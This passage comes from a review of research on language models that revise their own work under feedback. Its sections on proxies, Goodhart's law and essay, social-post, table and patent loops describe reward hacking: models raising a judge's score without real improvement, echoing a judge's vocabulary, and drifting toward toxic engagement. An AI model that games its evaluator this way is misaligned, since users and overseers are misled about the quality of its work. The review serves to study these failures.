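Putting several requests in one message worked better. As the number of requests rose, coverage improved for all five agents, the share of requests they granted stayed high, and the break rate fell. Part of the fall in the break rate may come from how it is counted. A revision can break criteria that have half credit, and a request can concern one of these. The more of them the message mentions, the fewer are left for the agent to damage by accident. The gain in coverage does not depend on this, and with a single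 longer list the agent also rewrites the report fewer times.

### An edit plan and a separate reviser

Chen's team tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 converted the feedback into a plan of local edits. Each edit was a deletion, insertion or modification, listed with a quotation of the exact place in the report. The agent also received a fixed instruction to change nothing else. In the second, a general-purpose model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, replaced the research agent as the reviser and could run up to ten web searches. The table shows the results for content requests.

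| Agent and method | Requests granted | Criteria broken | Change in coverage | Change in citation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no remedy | 91.9% | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | 93.2% | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 94.6% | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, no remedy | 88.0% | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 88.0% | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
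| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 92.0% | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

Both remedies cut breakage sharply, and coverage finally rose after revision, which confirms that much of the original damage was avoidable. A fairly small general model also preserved content better than the specialised agents that had written it, perhaps because it followed editing instructions better.

Citation faithfulness fell in every case except the edit plan with DR Tulu. The separate reviser had the best coverage but the worst citation faithfulness with both agents, so choosing it on coverage alone would sacrifice faithfulness. The remedies helped much less with format requests, where the lowest break rates were 14.5% for OpenAI's agent (down from 19.1%) and 12.1% for DR Tulu (down from 13.1%).

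### Feedback on how the agent did its research

In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents advice about their research, whereas a content request names something missing from the report. GPT-4.1 looked for patterns in the criteria that a report had met and missed, then wrote two or three suggestions about where to look. It was not allowed to give the missing facts. For a report on a company's finances, it might suggest using quarterly filings instead of annual totals.

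Three models, running as agents in LangChain's framework, worked on 50 research tasks with 1,998 criteria in total. At each turn, the agent planned, searched and rewrote the entire report, with the previous report and the feedback in its prompt. The feedback was either the same self-reflection message as before or two rounds of research advice. GPT-5.2 graded the reports, and the score is a weighted total out of 100.

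| Model | Revision | Criteria gained | Criteria lost | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Self-reflection | 174 | 112 | 37.8 → 40.2 |
| | First round of advice | 393 | 126 | 37.8 → 53.1 |
| | Second round of advice | 237 | 211 | 53.1 → 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Self-reflection | 158 | 145 | 44.8 → 44.9 |
| | First round of advice | 374 | 166 | 44.8 → 56.2 |
| | Second round of advice | 219 | 281 | 56.2 → 51.2 |
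| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Self-reflection | 199 | 198 | 57.2 → 56.7 |
| | First round of advice | 301 | 166 | 57.2 → 65.4 |
| | Second round of advice | 197 | 123 | 65.4 → 69.4 |

In the first revision, advice greatly increased the number of criteria that the agents gained but made little difference to the number they lost. Kumar and colleagues found the reverse with checkable instructions, where feedback mainly affected the losses. A likely reason for the difference is that these agents rewrote everything regardless of the message they received, which caused similar losses with or without advice.

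The two-rate formula explains why a second round of advice helped one model and hurt another. GPT-4.1 fixed 27.2% of its unmet criteria and broke 23.6% of the met ones, so its break-even point was about 54%. Its reports already met about 60% of the criteria, which is above that point, so they got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fixed 31.5% and broke only 9.0%, for a break-even point of 78%. Its reports met 69%, which is below that point, so they improved.

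Good advice can also fail because the agent can't find the evidence. On a task about the exchange operator CME Group, GPT-4.1 followed the suggestion to use quarterly filings but found only one of the two cash-flow figures it needed. It reported the other as unavailable, and the calculations that depended on it failed. The new report also replaced a correct net-income figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt from its list. The score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

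### How much text survives a rewrite

The prompt told the agents to keep everything in the old report that was still valid. Sabharwal and colleagues checked how much of the second report reappeared in the third:

| Model | Cited web addresses kept | Five-word sequences kept | Met criteria broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.0% | 1.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.2% | 6.6% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.0% | 26.7% | 9.0% |

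GPT-4.1 kept almost none of its original wording, so it had to meet nearly every criterion again. The model that kept the most text also broke the fewest criteria. With only three models, other differences between them could explain the pattern, but this mechanism is plausible.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash also avoided losing content by writing more. Its reports grew from 5,765 words to 9,295 and then 10,184, while those of the other two models stayed near 2,500 after the first revision. Its presentation score fell from 60.4 to 56.1 in the first guided revision and recovered only to 59.0 in the second. A reader who wanted a short briefing might well prefer the first version.

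Sabharwal's team also compared the reports that improved after the second round of advice with those that got worse. With GPT-4.1, the 21 that improved had averaged 44.7 beforehand, while the 27 that got worse had averaged 66.2. The team concludes that another round helps mainly when the current report is weak. This is a sensible stopping rule, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. If scores vary by chance, an unusually high one will tend to be followed by a lower one even if the quality of the agent's work has not changed. Scores will vary a lot for an agent that starts again each time, so it makes sense to save every version and keep the best.

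The two studies found different amounts of damage. Both tested LangChain's agent with GPT-4.1-mini, although Chen's team used an even smaller model for summarising. The agent broke 38.6% of covered criteria after a content request but 14.5% after the first round of research advice. The instruction to keep valid material may account for some of the gap. The questions and judges also differed, and Sabharwal and colleagues gave no half credit, so a partly damaged criterion could still count as met.

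### Long reports, simulated users and older agents

Neither study of research agents penalises length. Sonar's reports averaged 9,452 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about twice the length of the other agents' reports, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why Sonar's first drafts had the highest coverage. An agent can therefore add material without lowering its coverage score, although real readers have limited time. Under a word limit, agents would have to cut some material to add more, so some of the reported gains would come with losses elsewhere.

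The feedback was also unusually clear. Two of Chen's co-authors checked 100 simulated requests and found nearly all of them natural and specific enough to act on. Real users are sometimes vague or contradict themselves, which would probably make revision harder. They might also want something slightly different from what the judge looks for. The simulated user's content requests drew on the judge's explanation of what was missing, and the same judge then decided whether the agent had supplied it.

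None of the five agents in MR DRE uses a model from 2026. OpenAI's stronger o3 version still broke 19.1% of the criteria it had covered after content requests, but that test had only ten questions because each report cost an estimated $5 to $8. In the exact-length experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the newest models almost always succeeded, while small ones often failed. Current research agents could have much lower break rates than these, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 9.0% suggests.

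### Is some of the damage only grading noise?

A judge may give different verdicts on the same text, which inflates both rates. A criterion wrongly marked as unmet looks fixed when the next verdict is right, and one wrongly marked as met looks broken. Grading an unrevised report twice and counting the changed verdicts would control for this, but none of these three revision studies did so.

Chen's team tested whether break rates were above zero, and they were. But a break rate can't be negative, so even a little grading noise could produce that result. The team also checked 30 criteria that the judge had marked as broken, which is a better safeguard. Two of the co-authors agreed with 95.0% of the judge's verdicts on the first reports and 96.7% on the revised ones. If errors in the two verdicts are independent, about 92% of the breaks were real. However, the sample was small, and the co-authors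 saw the judge's verdicts before giving their own, which may have encouraged them to agree.

Studies that regraded other unchanged work suggest that judges can be quite consistent:

- In *ViDR* (2026), the closest match, one judge scored each of a sample of research reports three times, and the scores were stable. These were overall ratings, not verdicts on single criteria.
- In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers about software five times. It gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 checklist items.
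- In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 graded proposed code changes five times. Its verdicts varied on 2% of the items that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written and 9% of those from the weaker Qwen3-32B, so the wording of a checklist matters too.
- In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a second grading of medical answers on another day changed some individual comparisons but not the overall results.

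Noise at that level could not produce a break rate of 31%, but it matters more for the small figures. If GPT-4.1-mini reversed its verdict on 5% of covered criteria, that would account for more than half of the 8.5% that LangChain's agent appeared to break after self-reflection. GPT-4.1-mini is also a weaker judge than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, and it had much longer texts to read. Even consistent grades can be wrong. According to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), averaging repeated grades of an essay makes the score more stable but no more accurate.

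The writing also varies between attempts. If an agent answered the same question twice, without feedback or access to its first report, the two reports would meet somewhat different criteria. For agents that rewrite everything, a break rate should be compared with that difference, but neither study of research agents measured it.

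## When the loop's own score rises and independent judgement does not

Random grading errors make it harder to compare two drafts. Consistent errors can do more harm in a revision loop, because each rewrite may move the text further towards a feature the judge wrongly rewards. The score then goes up while the text gets no better, or gets worse.

### How a score can mislead a loop

A judge's score is a *proxy*, a measurement that stands in for what people want. Proxies tend to become less reliable once somebody tries to maximise them. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in British monetary policy in 1975, and Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) applies the law to scientific papers that authors revise to get a better review from an automated reviewer. AI researchers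 call it *reward hacking* when a system raises its score by exploiting errors in the measurement instead of doing the task better.

Reward hacking often happens during training, when the score changes the model. A revision loop doesn't change the model, but the score can still influence the text. Feedback steers revisions toward what the judge rewards, so if the judge wrongly scores a string of adjectives as vivid description, the next draft will probably have more adjectives. Keeping the highest-scoring draft adds to the problem, because that draft is often one the judge overrated by chance. Suppose six drafts are equally good and the judge's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the six scores will be about 1.3 points too high on average.

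Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes R for the true quality of an output and R̂ for the score that stands in for it. A clear warning sign is a revision for which

R̂(new) > R̂(old) but R(new) < R(old).

A judge's errors cause problems for a self-refinement loop when they depend on something a revision can change. A constant error is harmless, because a judge that gives every draft two points too many still ranks the drafts correctly. In one case that Wahi cites, an automated process rewrote the standing instructions of a model that looked for defects. One rewrite raised the share of explanations that passed a judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

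A rising score can be misleading because the judge measures its criterion badly, or because the revision damages a criterion that nobody is scoring. Suppose the judge scores the kettle description for vividness. If it just counts adjectives, readers who rate the text for vividness will see no improvement. But a revision could also make the text more vivid by calling a noisy kettle "whisper-quiet". Readers would then agree with the vividness score, and only a fact-check would reveal the error.

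### Five rounds of essay editing

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran an early experiment on misread criteria. They started with 23 human-written personal essays from college applications. The same model judged each essay, giving written feedback and scores out of ten, and then rewrote it. They ran this loop for five rounds with GPT-3.5 in both roles, and again with GPT-4.

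The rubric covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, plus an overall score. Twenty-three human annotators, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities, used the same rubric. Three of them graded each essay without seeing the conversation that had produced it, and nobody graded two versions from the same run. Because the annotators and the judge had the same instructions, a gap between their scores suggests that the judge misapplied the rubric.

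With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

Conventions was the only item on which scores from both GPT-3.5 and the annotators rose steadily. On the other three, the human scores either stopped rising after one round or fell in the last few. Grammar has clearer right answers than depth or style, which may be why GPT-3.5 was a better judge of conventions.

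One published run suggests what the judge was rewarding. A student's essay about leading a choral-speaking team ended with a joke about finishing in the top three. The judge asked for deeper reflection, and the author added two sentences after the joke, the second ending with "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration". The judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9, though many readers would say the essay had lost a good ending. In the next round the author returned the same text, and the judge cut the score for details from 9 to 7.

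Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of the judge grade each essay without the earlier conversation. With GPT-3.5, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so most of the inflation arose inside the loop. They then varied how many earlier rounds each role could see:

| Earlier rounds the author and judge could see | Gap between GPT-3.5's scores and human scores |
|---|---|
| One each | Clear |
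| Three each | Larger |
| One for one role, three for the other | Not statistically significant |

They suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. That is plausible, but it is odd that the problem disappears when just one role gets more history. With only 23 essays in each setting, the gap could also be missing because there is too little data to detect it.

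### Posts that became more engaging and more toxic

In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and two co-authors report that when a model repeatedly revised social media posts to make them more engaging, the posts also became more toxic, which the loop did not measure. The experiment used simulated humans instead of real readers, so it does not establish how people would have reacted.

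The loop's score may well have measured engagement accurately, since people respond to insults. A more accurate judge of engagement would not have solved the problem and might have made it worse. Some of the toxicity was probably avoidable, because a post can be engaging without it. But if the most engaging post on a topic is nasty, a loop that optimizes only for engagement will eventually produce it.

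There seems to be no published repeat of this experiment with newer models, so it remains unclear whether they would make the same trade.

### Newer models as writers and graders

The broadest recent test of a score-driven loop had more favourable results. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models find a dataset, analyse it and write a paper about it. A grader model marked each project on 26 items, and the writer revised it twice. Alexander paired every model with every other model and with itself. The average mark rose from 59% to 76%.

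A panel of the six models other than the writer also marked the final projects, and at least five of the six had played no part in the loop. The panel gave an average of 73% to projects revised with feedback and 65% to those revised without it. Feedback therefore raised the panel's marks, but mainly for the weaker models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% with feedback and 93% without, and GPT-6 Sol scored 93% and 92%.

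The panel consisted entirely of language models, which may share blind spots. To test this, Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a high-scoring project. Only one, the use of simulated data, substantially affected the marks. The marks for disclosing the use of AI were also misleading. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised its average on this item from 76% to 95%, although 17 of its 21 final projects credited an Anthropic model and none mentioned Google. The graders did not know who had written the project, so they could not tell whether a disclosure was true and could reward it for looking complete.

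Many of the changes were also too small to mean much. In the last revision, 51% were smaller than the typical difference between two marks the same grader gave the same project.

Hatzel and colleagues tested whether superficial edits alone could raise a score. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed 984 scientific papers and edited them in response to its own reviews, ten times each. The strictest version of the prompt allowed only cosmetic changes. As a control, the model rescored the unedited papers ten times.

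| Condition | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| No edits, only new reviews | 27% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits | 36% | 22% |
| Any edit, including invented evidence | 36% | 28% |

After editing, 36% of papers improved, but 27% improved without any edits. The cosmetic edits had a small effect, and allowing the model to invent evidence did not increase it. Perhaps the model rarely did so, or its new claims contradicted the rest of the paper. No human reviewed the edited versions, so some of the gain may reflect better writing.

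*LLM-REVal* (2025), another study of automated reviewing, suggests that language models may give lower scores to papers whose main contribution is to expose failures or risks, even when experts had rated them about as highly as other papers. A loop could exploit this error, because an author revising for such a reviewer would have a reason to play down such findings.

### Tables that had been right the first time

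*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) compares a model's scores for its own output with that output's similarity to the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted pictures of tables into HTML, the code used for web pages. The same model then went through seven rounds of scoring the output, listing errors and revising it. Afterwards, a program compared every version with the correct table and gave it a similarity score between 0 and 1.

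| Result | FinTabNet (476 financial tables) | OmniDocBench (272 tables from varied documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Average change after seven revisions | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Tables that improved | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| Tables that got worse | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Tables that lost more than 0.10 | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Average change if the judge chose the version | −0.006 to −0.018 | +0.005 to +0.007 |
| Average change with a perfect choice | +0.019 | +0.026 |

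(The range in the fifth row depends on how the program broke ties.)

On FinTabNet, keeping the first output worked better than choosing the version the judge scored highest. Better versions existed, but the judge could not identify them. When it scored pairs of different outputs, it gave both the same score in 49.1% of pairs on FinTabNet and 37.5% on OmniDocBench.

In a control loop, the model received its previous output and a general request to improve it, but no list of errors. On the 99 FinTabNet tables that both loops completed, the average loss was the same with or without the list, so bad feedback was not the main reason for the decline. Apparently, a request to improve a correct table is enough to make a model rewrite it. In a further experiment without feedback, telling the model to preserve the table's structure unless the picture clearly contradicted it cut severe losses on FinTabNet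 from 3.6% to 0.8%, but did not make the tables better on average.

The size of the average loss is uncertain, because the loss did not recur when Kim later reran the unrestricted loop. The loop's effect also varied between models in a smaller trial with 100 tables. A model with poor first outputs gained about 0.09, while one with good first outputs lost about 0.06, which fits the two-rate formula.

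The answer key is also a proxy. In one typical case, the judge objected to a section label in an ordinary cell, so the model turned the label into a heading across the whole table. That departed from the dataset's conventions, but a reader might find the new version just as clear. Kim's experiment had no human ratings, so the losses show only that the output became less similar to the key.

### Patent drafts and an attorney's opinion

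In *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol turned scientific reports into patent drafts, and a separate judge scored them from 1 to 10 on five aspects. For nine inventions, the model then revised its drafts using the judge's report. By the fourth round, the average score had risen from 5.43 to 6.71 at the lowest reasoning setting and from 6.26 to 7.18 at a much higher one. Without the report, the averages reached only 6.33 and 6.73, respectively.

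A patent attorney independently scored 22 drafts on the same five aspects. A correlation of 1 would mean the judge's and the attorney's scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

| Aspect | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's average minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure (how well the draft describes the invention) | 0.62 | +3.41 |
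| Readiness for filing | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience to objections from the patent office | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.85 |

The judge scored figures and disclosure far too high, but it ranked the drafts on them much as the attorney did, so a loop could still use those scores to choose between drafts. Its scores for the claims were almost exactly right on average but hardly related to the attorney's view of which drafts had strong claims. This matters because the claims define what a patent protects. A revision could raise the judge's score for the claims without the attorney finding them any stronger.

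Koike-Akino and colleagues therefore warn against treating a higher judge score as a professional improvement. Their main results do not compare the attorney's scores between rounds, so the real effect of the revisions remains unknown.

### When a model revises the marking scheme

A loop can also revise the checklist that a judge uses. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied checklists for grading reports on cloud security. A report passed only if it met every item. Some flawed reports omitted a real risk that the checklist's writer had not anticipated.

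Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed two sets of checklists for gaps and ambiguity over four rounds. A person had written one set, and a model had written the other and then corrected it using 36 reports that came with the right verdicts.

| Checklist | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught | Unanticipated omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 97% | 83% | 0% |
| The same, after self-review | 6% | 99% | 92% |
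| Corrected with labelled reports | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, after self-review | 81% | 85% | 8% |

Self-review made the human checklist better at catching faults, but almost no correct report could still pass it, because the model had added demands outside the task, such as advice on how to fix each problem. Results on the flawed reports alone would have looked like a success. Overall accuracy can also hide the failure. If nine in ten reports are flawed, a checklist that passes 6% of correct reports and catches 99% of flawed ones is about 90% accurate.

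This damage was avoidable, because the checklist in the third row caught more faults and still passed most correct reports. Its figures include the 36 reports used to correct it, but on the others it still passed 75% of the correct ones. Self-review damaged that checklist in a different way, when the model deleted an item it considered vague, one for checking whether the report covered every other real weakness. The checklist then missed most of the unanticipated omissions.

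Asgari and colleagues also let a model test its own revisions to a checklist. The initial checklist passed only 5.6% of correct reports. The model wrote 72 test reports and gave the verdict it expected for each. The judge's verdicts matched at least 71 of these in every round, but after three rounds the checklist still passed 5.6% of correct reports. The test reports reflected the model's own mistaken idea of a good report, so they could not reveal the mistake.

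### Do models favour their own drafts?

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, overrated their own output in translation, constrained generation and mathematics. In the translation test, a perfect translation scored 0 and a very bad one −25. Each model revised its translations up to ten times and kept a revision only if it gave the new version a higher score.

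GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice and then revised its translation twice. The first version mentioned "four rats", and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored it −11. The final version still had this error, and the main change was that the speaker "elaborated" instead of "added". GPT-4 now gave the translation a perfect 0, but the human score was still −11.

A graduate student rated 50 translations from before revision and 50 from after ten rounds for each of three models. The student found no measurable improvement, while the models' average overestimate grew:

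| Model | Overestimate before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 points | 14.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 points | 21.9 points |
| Gemini | 9.6 points | 17.6 points |

The translations did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure. A judge that cannot see the right answer may reward these qualities because they make a translation more plausible. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a similar weakness in judges used to train models. When a judge had to give its own answer before seeing the candidate's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 71.9%.

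The models in *Pride and Prejudice* could also improve when they had better feedback. A separate program with access to a correct translation marked the errors but did not correct them. With this feedback, GPT-4 raised the mice sentence's score from −11 to −1 in two revisions.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign that models protect their own drafts. They collected 85 drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as a ban on commas. For each draft, they prepared a small edit and confirmed with a checker that it fixed a fault without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the original conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

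The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so it could be due to chance. The comparison is also rough, because some of the outside models were much stricter than others. Their rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on whose drafts they were judging, while each draft-writing model's rate was close to 15%.

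The two findings are compatible because a model can overrate its own work without preferring it. A judge that gives every text 8 out of 10 when readers would give 5 overrates its own drafts and everyone else's equally. Alexander's results suggest that this general leniency explains part of the pattern. On average, models marked their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other models did. The gap was 37 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also gave everyone high marks. The two strictest graders, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, marked their own work 7 and 3 points lower than the others did.

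The tasks also differed in what the judge needed to know. A model can check whether an edit removes all the commas just by rereading the text, but to score a translation it needs to know what the original means. Selection probably added to the overestimates in *Pride and Prejudice*, since the loop kept only the revisions that the model itself scored higher.

General leniency may not explain everything. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase another system's translations, the quality fell, but each model scored the paraphrases more generously relative to their quality. This suggests that the models somewhat prefer their own style when they judge overall quality. Guey and Bougault did not test judgements of overall quality, and they used mid-sized models such as GPT-4o mini, so their result may not apply here.

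### What human ratings can show, and what they cost

In one of Guey and Bougault's cases, the author rejected an edit that added a required name to a limerick but spoiled its rhyme scheme. The checker tested only the listed instructions, so it had approved the edit. A human reader can notice damage that nobody thought to measure, and can also say whether they prefer the higher-scoring text.

Human ratings sometimes confirm that a loop worked. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), Gemma 3 27B wrote stories based on proverbs and revised them after feedback. Three people compared 40 pairs of first and final drafts without knowing which was which. They preferred the final draft in 29, 23 and 25 pairs, respectively.

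That is encouraging, but 40 pairs is a small sample. A single rater would have to choose the final version at least 27 times to rule out chance at the usual 5% level, and only one of the three did. If readers prefer the revised text only 55% of the time, a study needs about 780 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

The raters also disagreed about which stories had improved. All three made the same choice in 15 of the 40 pairs, and 13 of those choices favoured the final draft. If each rater had chosen the final draft as often as they did, but in random pairs, all three would have agreed on about 12, so their agreement was only slightly better than chance.

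Experts can disagree just as much. Among the papers that Hatzel and colleagues studied, the correlation between two human reviewers' scores for the same paper was only 0.26. Averaging helps, because if single reviewers correlate at r, the averages of two separate groups of k reviewers should correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.26, groups of three reach about 0.5, and reaching 0.8 takes around 11 reviewers per group. Few studies can recruit that many. The essay experiment used three annotators per essay, which already required roughly 2,800 gradings for the 23 originals and 920 revisions.

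The patent study had only one attorney, so it can't show whether another would have agreed. Its correlations are also imprecise because it had only 22 drafts. If the drafts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.87 for the overall score and from −0.33 to 0.50 for the claims. The judge may therefore be somewhat better at assessing claims than it appeared, or its scores for them may be negatively correlated with the attorney's.

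Human labels can become a target too if developers adjust a judge until it agrees with those labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge that matched the human label for 80% of the 15 software projects used to tune it, but for 51.9% of the full set of 54. If its verdicts on the original 15 stayed the same, it matched the label for 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

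## What else changes when a model rewrites a text to improve one quality

To find side effects that a single score would not show, researchers score a text on several scales, ask a model to change it on one or more of them, and measure how much each score changed.

When a rewrite changes a score that nobody mentioned, the change may be a forced trade-off, or it may be avoidable, as in the kettle example. The measures can also force the change if both scores depend on the same feature, such as word length. A score based on letters per word and one based on syllables per word will usually rise together, whatever a reader thinks of the text.

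### Measuring a missed target and a side effect

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, used four scales: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A formula calculates each score, and the researchers rescaled all four to run from 0 to 1. A text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request to rewrite it is an arrow from the original text, z₀, to a target, z*. The rewrite lands at a third point, ẑ. Three measures compare the result with the request:

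- steering error = the distance between z* and ẑ
- miscalibration = the part of that error along the requested direction ÷ the distance from z₀ to z*
- side-effect score = the part of that error at right angles to the requested direction ÷ the distance from z₀ to ẑ

Suppose a user wants a rewrite to raise formality by 0.4 and leave reading difficulty unchanged, but it raises both by 0.3. Formality falls 0.1 short of the target, so the miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. The total change is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, and the unwanted change in reading difficulty is 0.3, so the side-effect score, which the study calls "orthogonality", is 0.3 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.71.

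Chang and colleagues tested 16 models, none newer than spring 2025, including GPT-4.1, o3-mini and several from the Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. Each of the 2,048 requests asked for changes on three scales and none on the fourth. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects improved much less. The best median side-effect score was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B, which is about the same as the score of the rewrite in the example above. Movement in a random direction would typically score about 0.9.

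Llama 3.3 70B also did worse when a request went against the tendency of difficult English texts to be formal. Its median steering error was 0.404 when reading difficulty and formality had to move in the same direction and 0.535 when they had to move in opposite directions.

Telling a model to change nothing else, even if the result sounded unnatural, did not solve the problem of side effects. Making several attempts helped more. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote four versions and the researchers kept the one with the lowest steering error, the median side-effect score was 0.673, better than any model's score from a single attempt. At least some of the side effects were therefore avoidable, even for a small model. But this method used a lot of compute for a small gain, since each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median steering error by at most 0.031.

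Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar design to new chat replies in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*. They asked eight models to reply in one of 13 styles, such as "friendly" or "expert", and had a judge compare each reply with a neutral one on all 13. On the 12 unrequested styles, the styled reply's win rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 points. Some of that difference is unavoidable because the styles overlap in meaning, and a more caring reply will usually seem more empathetic too. Other shifts were unwelcome, such as six of the eight models sounding less professional when asked for a friendly reply in everyday conversation. Attempts to restore the lost quality, through prompts or further training, often weakened the requested style.

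### Why an informal rewrite became harder to read

In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the instruction was to make a news story about a television talent show much more informal and to change nothing else. Llama 3.1 8B returned the story unchanged. After extra training, the model wrote a version full of "like", "totally" and "you know". Its formality score fell from 56.7 to 39.4, as requested, but its reading-difficulty grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6. The grade approximates a year of American schooling, and the formula is

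grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The filler words and run-on clauses lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which added 0.39 × 10 = 3.9 grades. The average word became about 0.1 syllables shorter, which subtracted 11.8 × 0.1 = 1.2 grades. The net rise was 2.7 grades.

This result was avoidable, because the formality score depends on parts of speech and not on sentence length. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. The model could have kept its slang and replaced some of the "and"s with full stops. An average of 26 words per sentence would have kept the grade at 9.9.

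The side effect was avoidable, but it may have been mostly a change in the score, and it is unclear whether a reader would have noticed any harm. The formula scores a long string of short, chatty clauses as difficult simply because there is no full stop between them.

In another example, the same model separated the two scales when asked to make a message about a farewell party more formal but easier to read. The untrained model raised the average word length from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which adds about seven grades to the reading level. The trained model raised it to only 1.4 and cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which more than made up for the longer words. This case had the largest improvement in side effects, so it is not typical.

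### What reinforcement learning did and did not repair

The extra training was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and is adjusted to make the better ones more likely. Chang and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 8B with only two scales, reading difficulty and formality, and one requested change at a time. The table gives averages for 1,024 requests about texts the model had not seen in training.

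| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the whole error made the model far better at reaching the target but did not reduce its side effects. The untrained model's average side-effect score is misleadingly low because the model returned the text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which produced no side effects. Among the texts it changed, the average was about 0.17, roughly the same as the trained model's.

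In the last two rows, training traded one metric for another. Rewarding only accuracy along the requested direction more than doubled the side effects, and rewarding only the absence of side effects made the model miss its targets by more than before.

Chang and colleagues also tested requests for two changes at once, which the training had not included. Before training, the average side-effect score was 0.114 higher when the changes went in opposite directions than when they went in the same direction. After training, the two averages differed by only 0.005. Chang and colleagues interpret this as better independent control of the two scales, but the gap shrank mainly because the model got worse at the easier requests, those for changes in the same direction. Their score rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for opposite changes improved only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317.

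### Literary translation: better style, uncertain accuracy

Formulas can't measure whether a rewrite keeps the meaning of a text. When the text is a translation, reviewers can check the rewrite against the source text. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had nine models translate literary texts in seven language pairs, six from English and one from Japanese to Chinese, and revise the results up to four times. The most reliable procedure was to translate a long passage in one go and then revise it a sentence or so at a time, with a prompt that simply asked for a better translation.

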